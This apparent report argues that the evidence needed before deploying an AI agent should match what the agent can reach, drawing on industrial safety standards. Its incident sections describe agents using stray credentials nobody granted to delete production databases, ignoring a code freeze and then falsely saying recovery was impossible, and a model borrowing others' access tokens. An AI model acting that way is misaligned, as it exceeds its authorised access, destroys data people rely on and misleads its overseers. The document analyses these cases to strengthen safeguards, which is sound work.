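# How Much Evidence an AI Agent Needs Before Deployment, Given What It Can Touch

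## Why the evidence should depend on what an agent can touch

An AI agent is an AI model that can act through tools, for example by running commands, querying databases, sending messages or making payments. Before deploying an agent, an organisation has to decide how much it needs to know about the agent's behaviour. Safety engineers have long faced a similar question about industrial equipment, and they usually demand more evidence when a failure would do more harm. The international standard IEC 61508, for example, sorts safety functions into four "safety integrity levels" with increasingly strict requirements. Two incidents in which coding agents deleted live databases, one in 2025 and one in 2026, show why the question now matters for agents too.

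### Two deleted databases

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, the company was using Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task. The company's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the task involved only the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. The agent ran into a credential mismatch there. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens a program uses to prove that it has permission to do something.

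Without stopping to ask, the agent looked for another credential, found a token in a file unrelated to the task, and used it to send a single request to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. In nine seconds, the request deleted a storage volume that held both the production database, the live one customers relied on, and its backups.

A request of this kind is a tool call. The model writes a command in a fixed format, ordinary software executes it, and the result goes back to the model as text. Railway's software checked that the token was valid and carried out the request without requiring a person to confirm it.

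The next morning people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of them. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old, and he spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Farrant (2026) reported in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* that the outage lasted more than 30 hours and that Crane later confirmed the lost data had been recovered.

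Crane and Railway agree on the sequence of events but disagree about whether the token's access could have been narrower. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he writes that Railway offered no way to restrict a token by operation, environment or resource. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens did exist, some of them tied to a single project or environment, and that this one had account-wide access because the setup process did not make the choice obvious. Crane is partly right, since none of the tokens Abdelwahab lists for a customer's own scripts is limited to one kind of operation, such as managing domains. But a token confined to staging should have kept the agent from reaching the production volume.

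Nine months earlier, something similar had happened at Replit, which sells a platform for building software with an agent. Fortune (2025) reported that Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur trying out the platform, had declared a "code and action freeze" and that the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. The agent nevertheless deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then falsely told Lemkin that restoring the earlier state would not work, but he recovered the data by hand.

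Such cases continue. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported on a coding agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season of a TV show.

### Consequence, safeguard and evidence

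A safeguard is anything meant to prevent a harmful action or limit its damage. The PocketOS agent had prompt-based safeguards, which are written instructions that work only if the model follows them. Some were in Cursor's system prompt, a standing text that the model reads before it starts a task, and others were project rules that PocketOS had added. One rule forbade destructive commands in git, the program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. As the agent quoted it, the rule did not mention storage volumes, so protecting them also depended on the model sensibly applying the rule beyond its wording. Lemkin's freeze seems to have been prompt-based too, since nothing outside the model stopped the deletion.

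An enforced limit, by contrast, is a restriction imposed by software or hardware outside the model, so it holds whatever the model decides. Crane concluded that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing". Both vendors responded to the incidents mainly with enforced limits. Replit began automatically separating development databases from production databases. Railway began delaying every deletion requested through its programming interface by 48 hours, as its dashboard already did, so that customers can undo it.

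Discussions of such incidents tend to conflate three separate questions: how bad a failure would be, how strong the safeguards against it are, and how good the evidence is that those safeguards work.

The size of a loss depends on what the agent can affect and who relies on it. Losing the PocketOS database would have hurt the rental firms just as much if an employee, rather than an agent, had deleted it. A better model makes such a loss less likely but doesn't reduce its size.

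A safeguard's strength is how much it reduces the chance of harm or the damage done. Assurance evidence is the tests, analyses, proofs, reviews and operating records offered to justify trusting a system for a stated use. A safeguard can be strong while the evidence for it is thin. Railway kept disaster backups at another site, and the data did come back, but more than 30 hours after the deletion the company could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. If thorough testing shows that a filter misses one attack in ten, the filter is weak but the evidence about it is excellent, and its owner knows to add something else. The worst position is to rely on a safeguard that does not exist, as PocketOS did when it assumed, without anyone checking, that a token meant for managing domains could do nothing else.

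The words "for a stated use" matter too. Railway's chief executive replied to Crane that the deletion should have been impossible and that the company had "evals" (tests of how an AI system behaves) for this. The evals that Abdelwahab describes are for Railway's own chat assistant, which holds destructive changes for the user to review. PocketOS was running a different agent, which used an older route into Railway's systems, so the assistant's results, however good, did not apply to that agent.

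There was also evidence about the model itself in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a long report on its pre-release tests that Anthropic published in February 2026. One set of tests covered more than a hundred realistic coding scenarios, some of which involved risky actions such as deleting data volumes. The new model was more consistently cautious than its predecessor. About ten weeks later, it deleted a data volume at PocketOS. The finding may well have been correct, but an operator can't learn from a comparison of two models how often the better one fails. Anthropic wrote that the roughly 100,000 queries used in a separate audit were a tiny number compared with a full deployment, and that the audit was bound to miss some very rare failures.

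The agents' own explanations deserve less weight than the press gave them. When their users asked what had happened, both agents produced text admitting that they had broken rules, which headlines called a confession or an apology. A model generates such text after the event, from the same conversation its user can read, and the text may or may not describe what led to the action. The Replit agent generated its false statement about recovery in the same way. The record of tool calls shows what happened much more reliably.

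### Why one bar does not fit every agent

Gathering good evidence takes a lot of work. For the audit just mentioned, Anthropic ran about 2,400 investigations per model, based on scenarios that had taken many person-days to devise. It also gathered hundreds of observations from staff who used early versions, and had another model check about a tenth of the actions in its internal coding work. A firm that wants an agent to answer questions about the staff handbook cannot do this much testing and has little reason to.

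Suppose an owner demands the same evidence before deploying each of four agents. A documents assistant reads files and answers questions but cannot change anything. A coding agent edits programs and runs them. A payments agent sends money to suppliers. An infrastructure agent creates and removes the servers, databases and networks that everything else runs on. If the requirement is light enough for the documents assistant to meet with reasonable effort, the infrastructure agent will go live with almost nothing known about how it handles deletion. If the requirement is strict enough for the infrastructure agent, the documents assistant will probably never be approved, or staff will use one without asking.

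Data on actual use support the same conclusion. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to have some human involvement, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. A Claude model made these judgements, often with little view of the surrounding system. On average, agents do fairly harmless things under some supervision. But 0.8% of the sample is about 8,000 apparently irreversible actions, and they may not be spread evenly across agents. On a risk scale from 1 to 10, agents that sent meeting reminders averaged 1.7, while those that moved reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 4.8, though some of the riskier activity may have been simulated. Anthropic warns that averages can hide the riskier deployments, and a standard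 based on the typical tool call would not account for them.

A uniform rule is simple, and nobody can escape it by describing an agent as harmless. A graded system, however, gives every owner a reason to rate their own agent low. That drawback is tolerable only if the rating rests on facts that someone else can check, which rules out relying on the description of the agent's job.

### Access that nobody granted

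The PocketOS case shows how badly a job description can mislead. The agent reached the production database through a file nobody had thought about, even though it was a coding agent with a task in a test environment and most reviewers would have rated it low risk.

Anthropic's system card describes two similar cases from the company's pilot use of the same model. In one, a user asked the model to submit a code change on GitHub, a site for sharing code, but had not logged it in. The model searched an internal system, found a misplaced access token that it was aware belonged to someone else, and used it. In the other, the model lacked a tool for searching the company's internal knowledge base, so it found a token for Slack, the workplace chat service, and used it to post a question to a chatbot in a public channel from the user's account. Monitoring of the internal coding work found occasional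 further instances.

The main worry about matching evidence to access is that an agent may be able to obtain more access than its owner gave it. That original access would then be a poor guide to the harm the agent can do, and a light check for a "low-risk" agent may be a mistake.

The best reply is to rate the agent's reach, meaning everything it could affect with the access it has or could obtain, whatever its task. Some agents will then need more evidence than their tasks suggest. A coding agent on a developer's laptop can reach whatever the developer's saved credentials open, and if these include production systems, it belongs in the same class as the infrastructure agent. A documents assistant is harmless only while all it can do is read. Once somebody gives it a command line to convert awkward file formats, it may have the same reach as a coding agent.

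Reach is also hard to establish. Crane's team had the token on their own machine but did not know what it could do. It is prudent to assume that a credential opens everything until someone has tested it. A more capable model may also find routes that an earlier one missed, so an estimate of reach can go out of date even if the permissions stay the same. These difficulties do not justify a uniform bar, which would have left the same token in the same file. They do mean that the assessment has to begin with the agent's surroundings, before anyone tests the model.

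### The order of work

1. Find the reach. List the agent's tools, then search the machines and accounts it can get at for credentials, and test what each of them opens. At PocketOS this would have meant looking through the disk for stray tokens.

2. Rate the consequences. Take the worst credible result of a failure within that reach and grade it as minor, moderate, serious or severe. Give no credit at this stage for the model's good behaviour, since that is the thing still in doubt.

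3. Reduce the consequences by enforced limits, such as narrower tokens, separate databases, delayed deletion or a cap on payments, and then rate them again. This step comes before any testing of the model because it is usually cheaper. Someone can check in an afternoon whether a token is able to delete a volume. To show that a model will practically never misuse such a token takes a very large number of trials.

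4. Decide what must still be shown about the model. Some harm will remain possible inside the limits. A payments agent with a cap on each transfer can still send many small sums to the wrong people, and if no further limit prevents this, its owner is relying on the model's behaviour and has to say how reliable that behaviour needs to be.

5. Gather that evidence, for the agent as it will actually run, with its real tools and the kind of material it will meet.

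6. Review the result when anything changes. A new model, tool or credential is an obvious occasion, but supervision can shift without anyone announcing it. Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent let it act without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that by their 750th session the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for new users, so they had not stopped watching. Still, an operating record from a period when a person approved every command is weak evidence about the same agent once nobody does.

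## How safety and security standards grade evidence

IEC 61508 is the broadest of the standards that match evidence to consequences, and it defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). The International Electrotechnical Commission first published it in 1998 and last revised it in 2010. It covers functional safety, the part of a plant's safety that depends on electrical or programmable systems acting correctly when something goes wrong, such as a system that closes a valve when pressure rises too far. Process plants, machinery, railways and cars have their own standards that build on it.

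### From a hazard to an integrity level

Under IEC 61508, engineers first assess the equipment and its ordinary controls as if there were no other safeguards. They identify the hazards (potential sources of harm, such as flammable gas under pressure) and estimate how often each could lead to an accident and how bad the accident would be. The result is the unprotected risk, which they compare with the tolerable risk set by a regulator, the company or society at large. If the unprotected risk is higher, safeguards have to close the gap, and the size of the gap determines how dependable they must be.

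Suppose a reactor's pressure control fails about once in five years, and without other protection each failure would burst the vessel and could kill someone. The company will tolerate a burst at most once in 10,000 years, so protection has to make bursts 2,000 times rarer. A mechanical relief valve that fails one time in ten makes them 10 times rarer. An automatic shutdown has to make them another 200 times rarer, so it can fail at most once in 200 demands. That is a probability of failure on demand of 0.005, which is in the band for SIL 2.

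| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The calculation assumes that the valve and the shutdown fail independently. Redmill (2000), in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, warns that such calculations need a very strong argument for independence. If one blocked pipe could disable both, the valve may not count toward the required risk reduction. The shutdown would then have to reduce the risk by the full factor of 2,000, and its requirement would rise to SIL 3.

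The first two columns of figures apply to functions used no more than about once a year, and the last column applies to functions used more often or continuously. The two scales match at one demand a year because a year has roughly 10⁴ hours. At that rate, a function that fails one time in ten will fail once in ten years, or about 10⁻⁵ times an hour.

Safeguards on AI agents will often face demands far more frequently than that, and a risk reduction factor is of little use to an owner who doesn't know how often the safeguard will have to work. For example, a payments agent might receive one fraudulent invoice a day and rely on a filter that misses between one in a hundred and one in ten. The filter has the failure probability of a SIL 1 function, yet it would let through between 4 and 37 fraudulent invoices a year.

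SIL 4 is the limit of what engineers believe they can build. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a teaching text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, notes that some industries refuse to use SIL 4 because they consider it unrealistic. Railway signalling relies on it because there are few other systems to help reduce the risk. If the required risk reduction exceeds what SIL 4 provides, engineers have to redesign the plant.

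### Why software needs another kind of grade

A manufacturer can use the records of thousands of similar relays to estimate how often a relay will wear out. Software instead fails when an input or condition triggers a mistake someone made in the specification or design, and it will fail again whenever the same circumstances recur. Engineers call this a systematic failure. Running a second copy alongside the first gives no protection, because it contains the same mistake.

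The usual way of calculating reliability, combining the failure rates of the parts, therefore does not work for software. Redmill adds that nobody can prove complex software free of faults, and that testing it enough to be highly confident in its reliability would take impracticably long.

IEC 61508 therefore uses the SIL to set both a target failure rate and how rigorously developers must work. Even SIL 1 calls for a quality system, documented and repeatable processes, thorough checking and independent assessment. For higher levels, tables in the standard's software part grade each technique as highly recommended, recommended, neutral or not recommended. In an extract that Lundteigen reproduces, the standard highly recommends strongly typed programming languages, which let a compiler catch many errors, at every level. It highly recommends automatic checks for error-prone parts of a language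 only at SIL 3 and SIL 4.

Manufacturers build some of these rules into their tools. The engineering company ABB lets programmers of one of its safety controllers use a graphical language for step-by-step sequences up to SIL 2 but not at SIL 3. When a program breaks a rule, the tool either displays a warning that the engineer must acknowledge or blocks the program from loading, depending on the SIL.

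Lundteigen defends the double use of the SIL on practical grounds. A failure probability sets a target for engineers but offers little guidance on how to design the software or which tools to use. The calculated probability also leaves out some types of failure and depends on uncertain data. Measurement still has a place, and an annex to IEC 61508 gives initial guidelines for judging existing software by its operating record.

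### What aviation, cars and computer security add

Airliner makers follow DO-178C, a standard for airborne software that the American body RTCA published in 2011. They assign the software a level based on the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft. The level determines how many objectives they must meet, such as having reviewers check the requirements for accuracy. For some objectives, the checker must be someone other than the person who did the work.

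| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but the number that need an independent check rises from 18 to 30. Level A also requires tests to show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

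Catastrophic failures also have a numerical target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that regulators want no such failure to be expected in the entire life of all aircraft of one type. Those aircraft make between 10⁸ and 10⁹ flights of about 90 minutes each, which gives a rate of about 10⁻⁹ per hour. Testing alone could not show that the target is met, since it would take around 115,000 years. The target applies to failures of the aircraft. DO-178C is more cautious than IEC 61508 in that it does not translate a software level into a failure rate.

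The rule about independence applies easily to AI agents. For example, the team that wants to launch a payments agent should not be the only one that tests it. The rules about code coverage are much less useful, because a neural network runs nearly the same code on every input, so a handful of tests would exercise all of it and show almost nothing about how the model behaves.

Carmakers use ISO 26262, which rates each hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from S1 for light injuries to S3 for probable deaths. Exposure rises from E1 to E4 the more often a car is in a situation where the failure would matter. Controllability rises from C1 to C3 as the driver or others become less likely to avoid the harm. The three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D. The standard's table is equivalent to adding the three numbers: 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives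 B and 7 gives A. For totals below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

A steering lock that engages at speed, for example, is rated S3 for severity, E4 for exposure and C3 for controllability, so it requires ASIL D. If the dangerous situation arose during only a small part of driving time, the exposure rating would drop to E3 and the required level to ASIL C.

An earlier guideline for vehicle software, which the British motor industry group MISRA issued in 1994, graded failures by controllability alone, from "nuisance only" up to "uncontrollable". It did not rate the outcome of a road accident because that was too speculative.

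Controllability fits AI agents well. At PocketOS, the deletion took nine seconds and nobody could have intervened, so it would get the worst controllability rating. Railway's later 48-hour delay made the same mistake controllable without changing the agent. Exposure is harder to use safely, since it lowers the overall rating for circumstances that seem rare. PocketOS would probably have rated an agent's chance of finding a powerful token very low, because nobody knew the token was powerful.

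The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, separate a product's security functions from the evidence that they work, while the other regimes tend to combine the two. A document called the security target lists what the product is supposed to do, such as checking passwords or encrypting files, together with the threats it should resist and the conditions it assumes. An evaluation assurance level (EAL), from 1 to 7, describes how thoroughly evaluators have examined whether it does so. EAL1 involves basic functional testing, EAL4 a methodical review of the design, and EAL7 a formally verified design. A higher EAL adds no security functions but gives better grounds for believing that the product performs those listed.

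Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in 2002, but against requirements that assumed well-managed, non-hostile users and only casual attempts to break in. Respectable evidence therefore supported only a modest security claim. A buyer who looked only at the EAL4 rating would have learned little about how the system would cope with a determined attacker.

The higher levels also require evaluators to search for weaknesses as increasingly capable attackers would. Safety standards mostly deal with accidents, but an agent that reads email or web pages must also withstand prompt injection by people who adapt to its defences. Its test report should therefore state how skilled and persistent the testers were.

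### The case against integrity levels

Redmill describes many misuses of SILs, most of which separate the number from the analysis that produced it. Suppliers advertise a "SIL 3 pump", although a SIL belongs to a safety function in a particular plant. Engineers reuse a component because the old and new systems have the same SIL, even though a small difference in use can make it dangerous. They also forget that a protection system can itself cause harm, as when a fire suppression system suffocates people in a room where there is no fire. A SIL also doesn't specify which qualities a system needs. In one case, a momentary loss of power crashed an air traffic control system, and controllers had no radar for about an hour while it restarted. A reliability target would not have ensured the quick recovery they needed.

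Redmill also passes on a warning from two other engineers, Hamilton and Rees, that developers who follow the SIL 2 process have shown only that they followed it, not that their system meets SIL 2. He thinks following the process increases confidence in the software but usually doesn't show that the software has reached its target.

An organisation that borrows from these standards should probably not use their labels, because calling a payment cap "SIL 2" would suggest an analysis that nobody has done.

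A deeper objection is that the prescribed techniques may not produce the promised failure rates. McDermid, a software safety researcher at the University of York, examined whether the risk from software varies with its level, and questioned several of the assumptions behind the standards. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly observe in *Software Safety Arguments* that developers show software is fit for use mainly by appealing to the standards, with supporting evidence such as test results. McDermid would prefer to start from evidence about the finished product.

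Bishop (2005) quantifies this objection in *SILs and Software*. He finds no technical basis for the link between the techniques that IEC 61508 recommends and the failure rates it implies, and he uses a simple model to show how demanding those rates are. The model assumes that developers remove a fault the first time it causes a failure. If a fault causes failures at a rate of r per hour, the chance that it stays hidden through T hours of testing is e^(−rT), so its expected contribution to the failure rate after testing is r × e^(−rT). This contribution is small for faults that cause frequent failures, because developers will almost certainly find them, and for faults that hardly ever cause any. It is largest at r = 1/T, where it equals 1/(eT). With N faults, the expected failure rate after testing is therefore at most N/(eT).

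After 10,000 hours of testing, this bound guarantees the weakest rate in the SIL 1 band only if the expected number of dangerous faults is at most 0.27, which means there must be at least a 73% chance that the software contains no dangerous faults. For SIL 4, that chance must be at least 99.97%.

Bishop then looks at a real safety-related program of 200,000 lines, developed by a process that complied with SIL 1. The developers found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous, and he estimated that one or two dangerous ones remained. After the final 1,060 hours of testing, the model's worst case was one dangerous failure every 1,440 to 2,880 hours. SIL 1 requires at least 100,000 hours between dangerous failures.

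The equipment then ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, so the model was probably pessimistic. But even a generous estimate from that record, 14,000 hours, falls well short of SIL 1. The system was still safe enough to use, because other protections limited the effect of its failures. This is one project, though Bishop considers its data fairly typical.

The same process might well have met the target for a program of 10,000 lines, because that program would have had far fewer faults. No table of techniques by SIL accounts for program size, even though a technique that works for a small program can fail for a large one. Similarly, a check that is adequate for a short script that releases payments may be inadequate for an agent with dozens of tools.

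### What defenders reply

The best evidence for the traditional approach comes from aviation. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) write in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that the software met its safety requirements. Developers achieved this record mostly through code reviews, automated analysis and testing, with very little formal proof. Where modern aircraft have failed, the requirements themselves were at fault. Before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with the danger that a single faulty sensor could trigger the MCAS flight control software.

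The impressive record is evidence for the whole system of aviation safety, including trained pilots, backup equipment and accident investigation. It does not show how much the levels contribute, or that level A software fails less often than level B. It also suggests that a large share of the effort should go into deciding what the system must never do. The PocketOS rule, for example, prohibited destructive git commands but did not mention storage volumes.

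Bishop partly defends the standard's demand for much more work at each higher SIL. In his model, moving up one SIL means cutting the number of remaining dangerous faults by a factor of ten. But nobody can easily say how large a reduction the extra work achieves. Bloomfield and Rushby add that good development evidence and operating experience reinforce each other. Someone with strong reasons to think a system is free of faults can conclude more from a period without failures than someone who knows nothing about how it was built.

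Def Stan 00-56, a British defence standard that Redmill describes, dealt with the uncertainty by limiting what anyone could claim. It had six categories of likelihood, from "frequent" to "incredible". Developers could not claim a likelihood of failure below "remote" for a single function, however good it appeared to be and even if they had followed the SIL 4 process. To bring a catastrophic risk down to "improbable", they had to add a second function. The standard also allowed two independent SIL 3 components to make up a SIL 4 function, under strict rules. Redmill warns against combining components this way under IEC 61508, which has no such rule.

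These arguments support using the consequences of failure to decide how much work to do, but they don't support treating the completed work as proof of a failure rate. The ceiling on credit for any one safeguard is also worth copying for AI agents. Two rules in the same system prompt, for example, are far from independent, because whatever leads the model to ignore one may lead it to ignore the other.

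### Where AI components fit

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists AI in a table of software design techniques, under the heading "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, by the chip maker Analog Devices, reports that the standard is neutral on the technique at SIL 1 and does not recommend it at any higher level. Lundteigen goes further and writes that this edition does not permit AI.

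Strictly, the entry is milder than that. It concerns a single use of AI, and "not recommended" still lets developers use a technique if they can justify it to their assessor. In practice, though, Lundteigen's reading is mostly right. She lists properties that the standard calls for in safety software and that AI can hardly provide. Training data describe the intended behaviour only implicitly, so there is no precise specification to check the system against. Reviewers cannot read a trained model as they would code. The model may also behave unpredictably in situations that its training data did not cover.

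Engineers raised similar objections to ordinary software in the 1980s, when programmable controllers began to replace relays. They argued that software was less transparent, could hide faults for years and was too easy to change. Industry didn't agree on the first edition of IEC 61508 until 1998. The precedent gives some reason for optimism about AI, but those engineers could restrict the programming language until people could understand the code, and nobody has found an equivalent restriction that leaves a large language model useful.

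The most detailed official attempt to fit AI into functional safety is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces its text as an Indian standard. The report's guidance is not binding. It sorts AI components into three classes. For Class I, existing safety standards are sufficient. For Class II, they are not, but developers can close the gap with additional methods. For Class III, no known set of methods is sufficient.

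A single product can contain components of different classes. The software libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III. A general-purpose language model acting as an agent probably belongs in Class III, because its developers cannot specify in advance what it should do in every situation.

The report also grades how the AI component is used. At level A1, it is part of the safety system and can make decisions there. At level C, it is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the function has to act. At level D, sufficient separation and control of its behaviour prevent it from affecting the safety function. For Class III components, the report offers no adequate method at any level from A1 to C. At level D, engineers can apply the existing approach to risk reduction whatever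 the component's class.

If a payments agent works behind a spending cap, its owner would want to place it at level D. That requires showing that the agent cannot alter or bypass the cap, and that the cap holds however often the agent runs into it. A coding agent that can edit its own sandbox settings could not qualify. The separation between the agent and the limit is what justifies level D, so most of the evidence has to concern the enforced limit.

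Under the Bureau of Indian Standards text, a system also needs the same level of safety whether or not it uses AI, so a developer cannot lower the target because the methods are immature. The text repeats the order of priority in IEC 61508 for reducing risk: safe design first, then guards and protective devices, and information for users last. A rule in a prompt addresses a model rather than a human user, but like a warning label, it works only if the reader acts on it.

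Binding requirements are still being written. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, describes the first part of a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440. That part will set requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional safety functions that protect systems using AI, and for AI as a development tool. A third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, will give examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. The committees are also reviewing the old entry on fault correction. For road vehicles, ISO (2024) has published a separate specification, PAS 8800, with a section on applying ISO 26262 to AI systems.

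Meanwhile, developers have to make their own case for safety. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the British Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), acknowledges a gap between how people build AI and the methods conventional standards recommend. It expects other safety arguments to fill that gap, and notes that no generally agreed norms of good practice exist yet. It recommends caution where the consequences could be severe and much is uncertain.

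In a 2024 report, Bloomfield and Rushby are more definite about what such an argument should look like. They write that critical systems have traditionally required a nearly complete understanding of how the critical parts behave, which is infeasible for AI based on machine learning. They would therefore rely on the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler components that engineers can understand and check. They accept that many systems will also need some work to make the AI itself trustworthy. A self-driving car, for example, can hardly detect other vehicles without machine learning, so even the components that guard against its AI's errors may depend on AI.

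Their 2025 paper breaks traditional assurance into steps and examines which ones AI disrupts. Specifying how a system works and verifying that it does so are difficult for any learned system. Developers of general-purpose models also do not know where customers will use them, so they cannot describe the surroundings, analyse the hazards or set the safety requirements for each use. Whoever builds the application has to do that work. Similarly, the American aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a particular aircraft.

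An organisation deploying an infrastructure agent may know little about how the model works, but it can find out which servers the agent can delete, who depends on them and how quickly they could be restored.

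## Rating the consequences of an agent's failure

A consequence rating describes the worst credible result of an agent's failure. A result is credible if someone can describe a sequence of actions that leads to it, using access that the agent has or that nobody has ruled out. The sequence may begin with a mistake by the model or with text that an attacker has placed in a document. The likelihood of either does not affect the rating.

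A formula adapted from banking shows what this leaves out. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, who both work in the US Federal Reserve System, start from the standard calculation of loan losses and arrive at:

expected harm ≈ probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

A consequence rating covers the severity of a failure and its blast radius, which is the number of records, accounts, systems or dollars within the action's scope. The probability of failure is estimated separately, from tests and other evidence.

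### Listing the reach

The list of what an agent can reach should describe one deployment, because the same product can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, give the example of an agent with read-only credentials in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and the same product with production credentials. Their record of a deployment includes the model version, tools, credentials and hosting environment. If the agent can pass work to a second agent, the record also includes what the second agent may do on the first one's behalf. Hsu and colleagues note that even teams that deploy agents do not always fully measure what those agents can reach.

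The list needs a line for everything the agent can read, change, send or spend, with a note of how somebody checked it. It should also include permissions the agent never uses. Nagaraj and Lee compare these to the unused part of a credit line, which banks partly count as exposure because a borrower in trouble may draw on it. Likewise, an attacker who takes control of an agent can use permissions its normal work never required.

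The number of tools an agent can use is a poor measure of the harm it could do. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a risk score that gives each tool a weight, from 0.5 for reading internal data to 5 for an irreversible action such as a wire transfer. Simply adding the weights would make 60 read-only connections count as much as six ways of moving money, so the paper limits how much the tools can add to the score. For a consequence rating, it is simpler to rate only the tool that could do the most harm.

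### Judging the worst result

Severity is the harm the action itself does. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing how agents act in risky situations, contrasts transferring $500 with transferring $500,000, and exposing operational logs with exposing authentication keys.

The rating counts the things an action touches separately from the things that depend on them. An agent that shuts down a login server touches one machine, but nobody in the company can sign in until the server is running again. The dependents are usually harder to count, since doing so requires asking other teams what they rely on.

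*AURA-Eval* distinguishes between restoring data and reversing a failure's effects in the real world. An administrator may restore a deleted booking system by the evening, but the customers who couldn't get a car that morning have already missed their appointments. The rating should depend on whether those real-world effects can be reversed.

Whether people can limit the damage depends on how quickly it happens compared with how quickly they notice it. Nagaraj and Lee define recoverability as the chance of detecting a harmful action in time, multiplied by the chance of remedying it once detected. If staff notice 80% of bad changes in time and can repair 90% of those, recoverability is 72%. That average is useful for a budget, but a worst-case rating has to account for the other 28%. Both chances may fall just when the potential harm is greatest, because an attacker who gains wider access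 can also suppress the logs. In a simulation with illustrative numbers, Nagaraj and Lee found that expected harm was 2.1 times the product of the factors' separate averages.

Requiring confirmation gives people time to intervene, and *AURA-Eval* counts any agent that needs it as fully overseen, even one with full administrator access. This is generous, because someone who sees only a request to run a command may approve it without knowing what it will delete. Hsu and colleagues set a better condition for agents that need approval for every material action, requiring the person who approves to see the specific resource the action will affect.

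Finally, small errors add up. Suppose an agent makes 500 payments a day and overpays one in a hundred by $200. The firm loses $1,000 a day, or $250,000 over 250 working days if nobody notices before the annual audit. Monthly checks would limit the loss to about $21,000. Even rare errors become likely when an agent acts often enough. If each action has a probability h of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful action in T actions is 1 − (1 − h)^T. For h = 1/10,000 and 500 payments a day, that chance is about 5% a day, and the firm can expect 12 or 13 harmful payments a year. The rating should therefore cover everything that could go wrong between one effective check and the next.

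### Four consequence levels

The scale below is a working scale for a company with a few hundred employees and annual revenue of around $50 million.

| Level | Money lost for good | Data | Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Up to $5,000 | A colleague sees a file meant for another team, or someone loses a few hours' work | One team has to wait for a few hours |
| Moderate | Up to $100,000 | A confidential document leaves the company, or one project's files are gone for good | Some customers lose service for up to a day |
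| Serious | Up to $2 million | Outsiders obtain personal records of hundreds of people, or months of business records are gone for good | Most customers lose service for hours or days |
| Severe | More than $2 million | Outsiders obtain sensitive records of tens of thousands of people, or the only copy of essential records is gone | Service stops for weeks, or people are in physical danger |

The column with the worst rating sets the level. Adding the columns together would require measuring every kind of harm in the same unit, and Nagaraj and Lee argue that there is no defensible way to equate an exposed customer record with a sum of money or a breach of regulations. Losses to customers, suppliers and strangers count as much as losses to the company.

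The boundaries are judgements, and no incident statistics support them. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar warning about its own severity ratings, which are based on the scope and reversibility of the harm, the agent's autonomy and the chance of detecting the failure beforehand. A hospital or a bank would need different amounts and examples. Whoever sets the boundaries should do so before rating any agent, because otherwise the agent's owner will be tempted to move one.

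### Files, credentials, payments and infrastructure

**Files.** An agent can delete files, corrupt them or show them to the wrong person. In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,000 files. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the post has since disappeared, so the details come from press accounts of one person's story.

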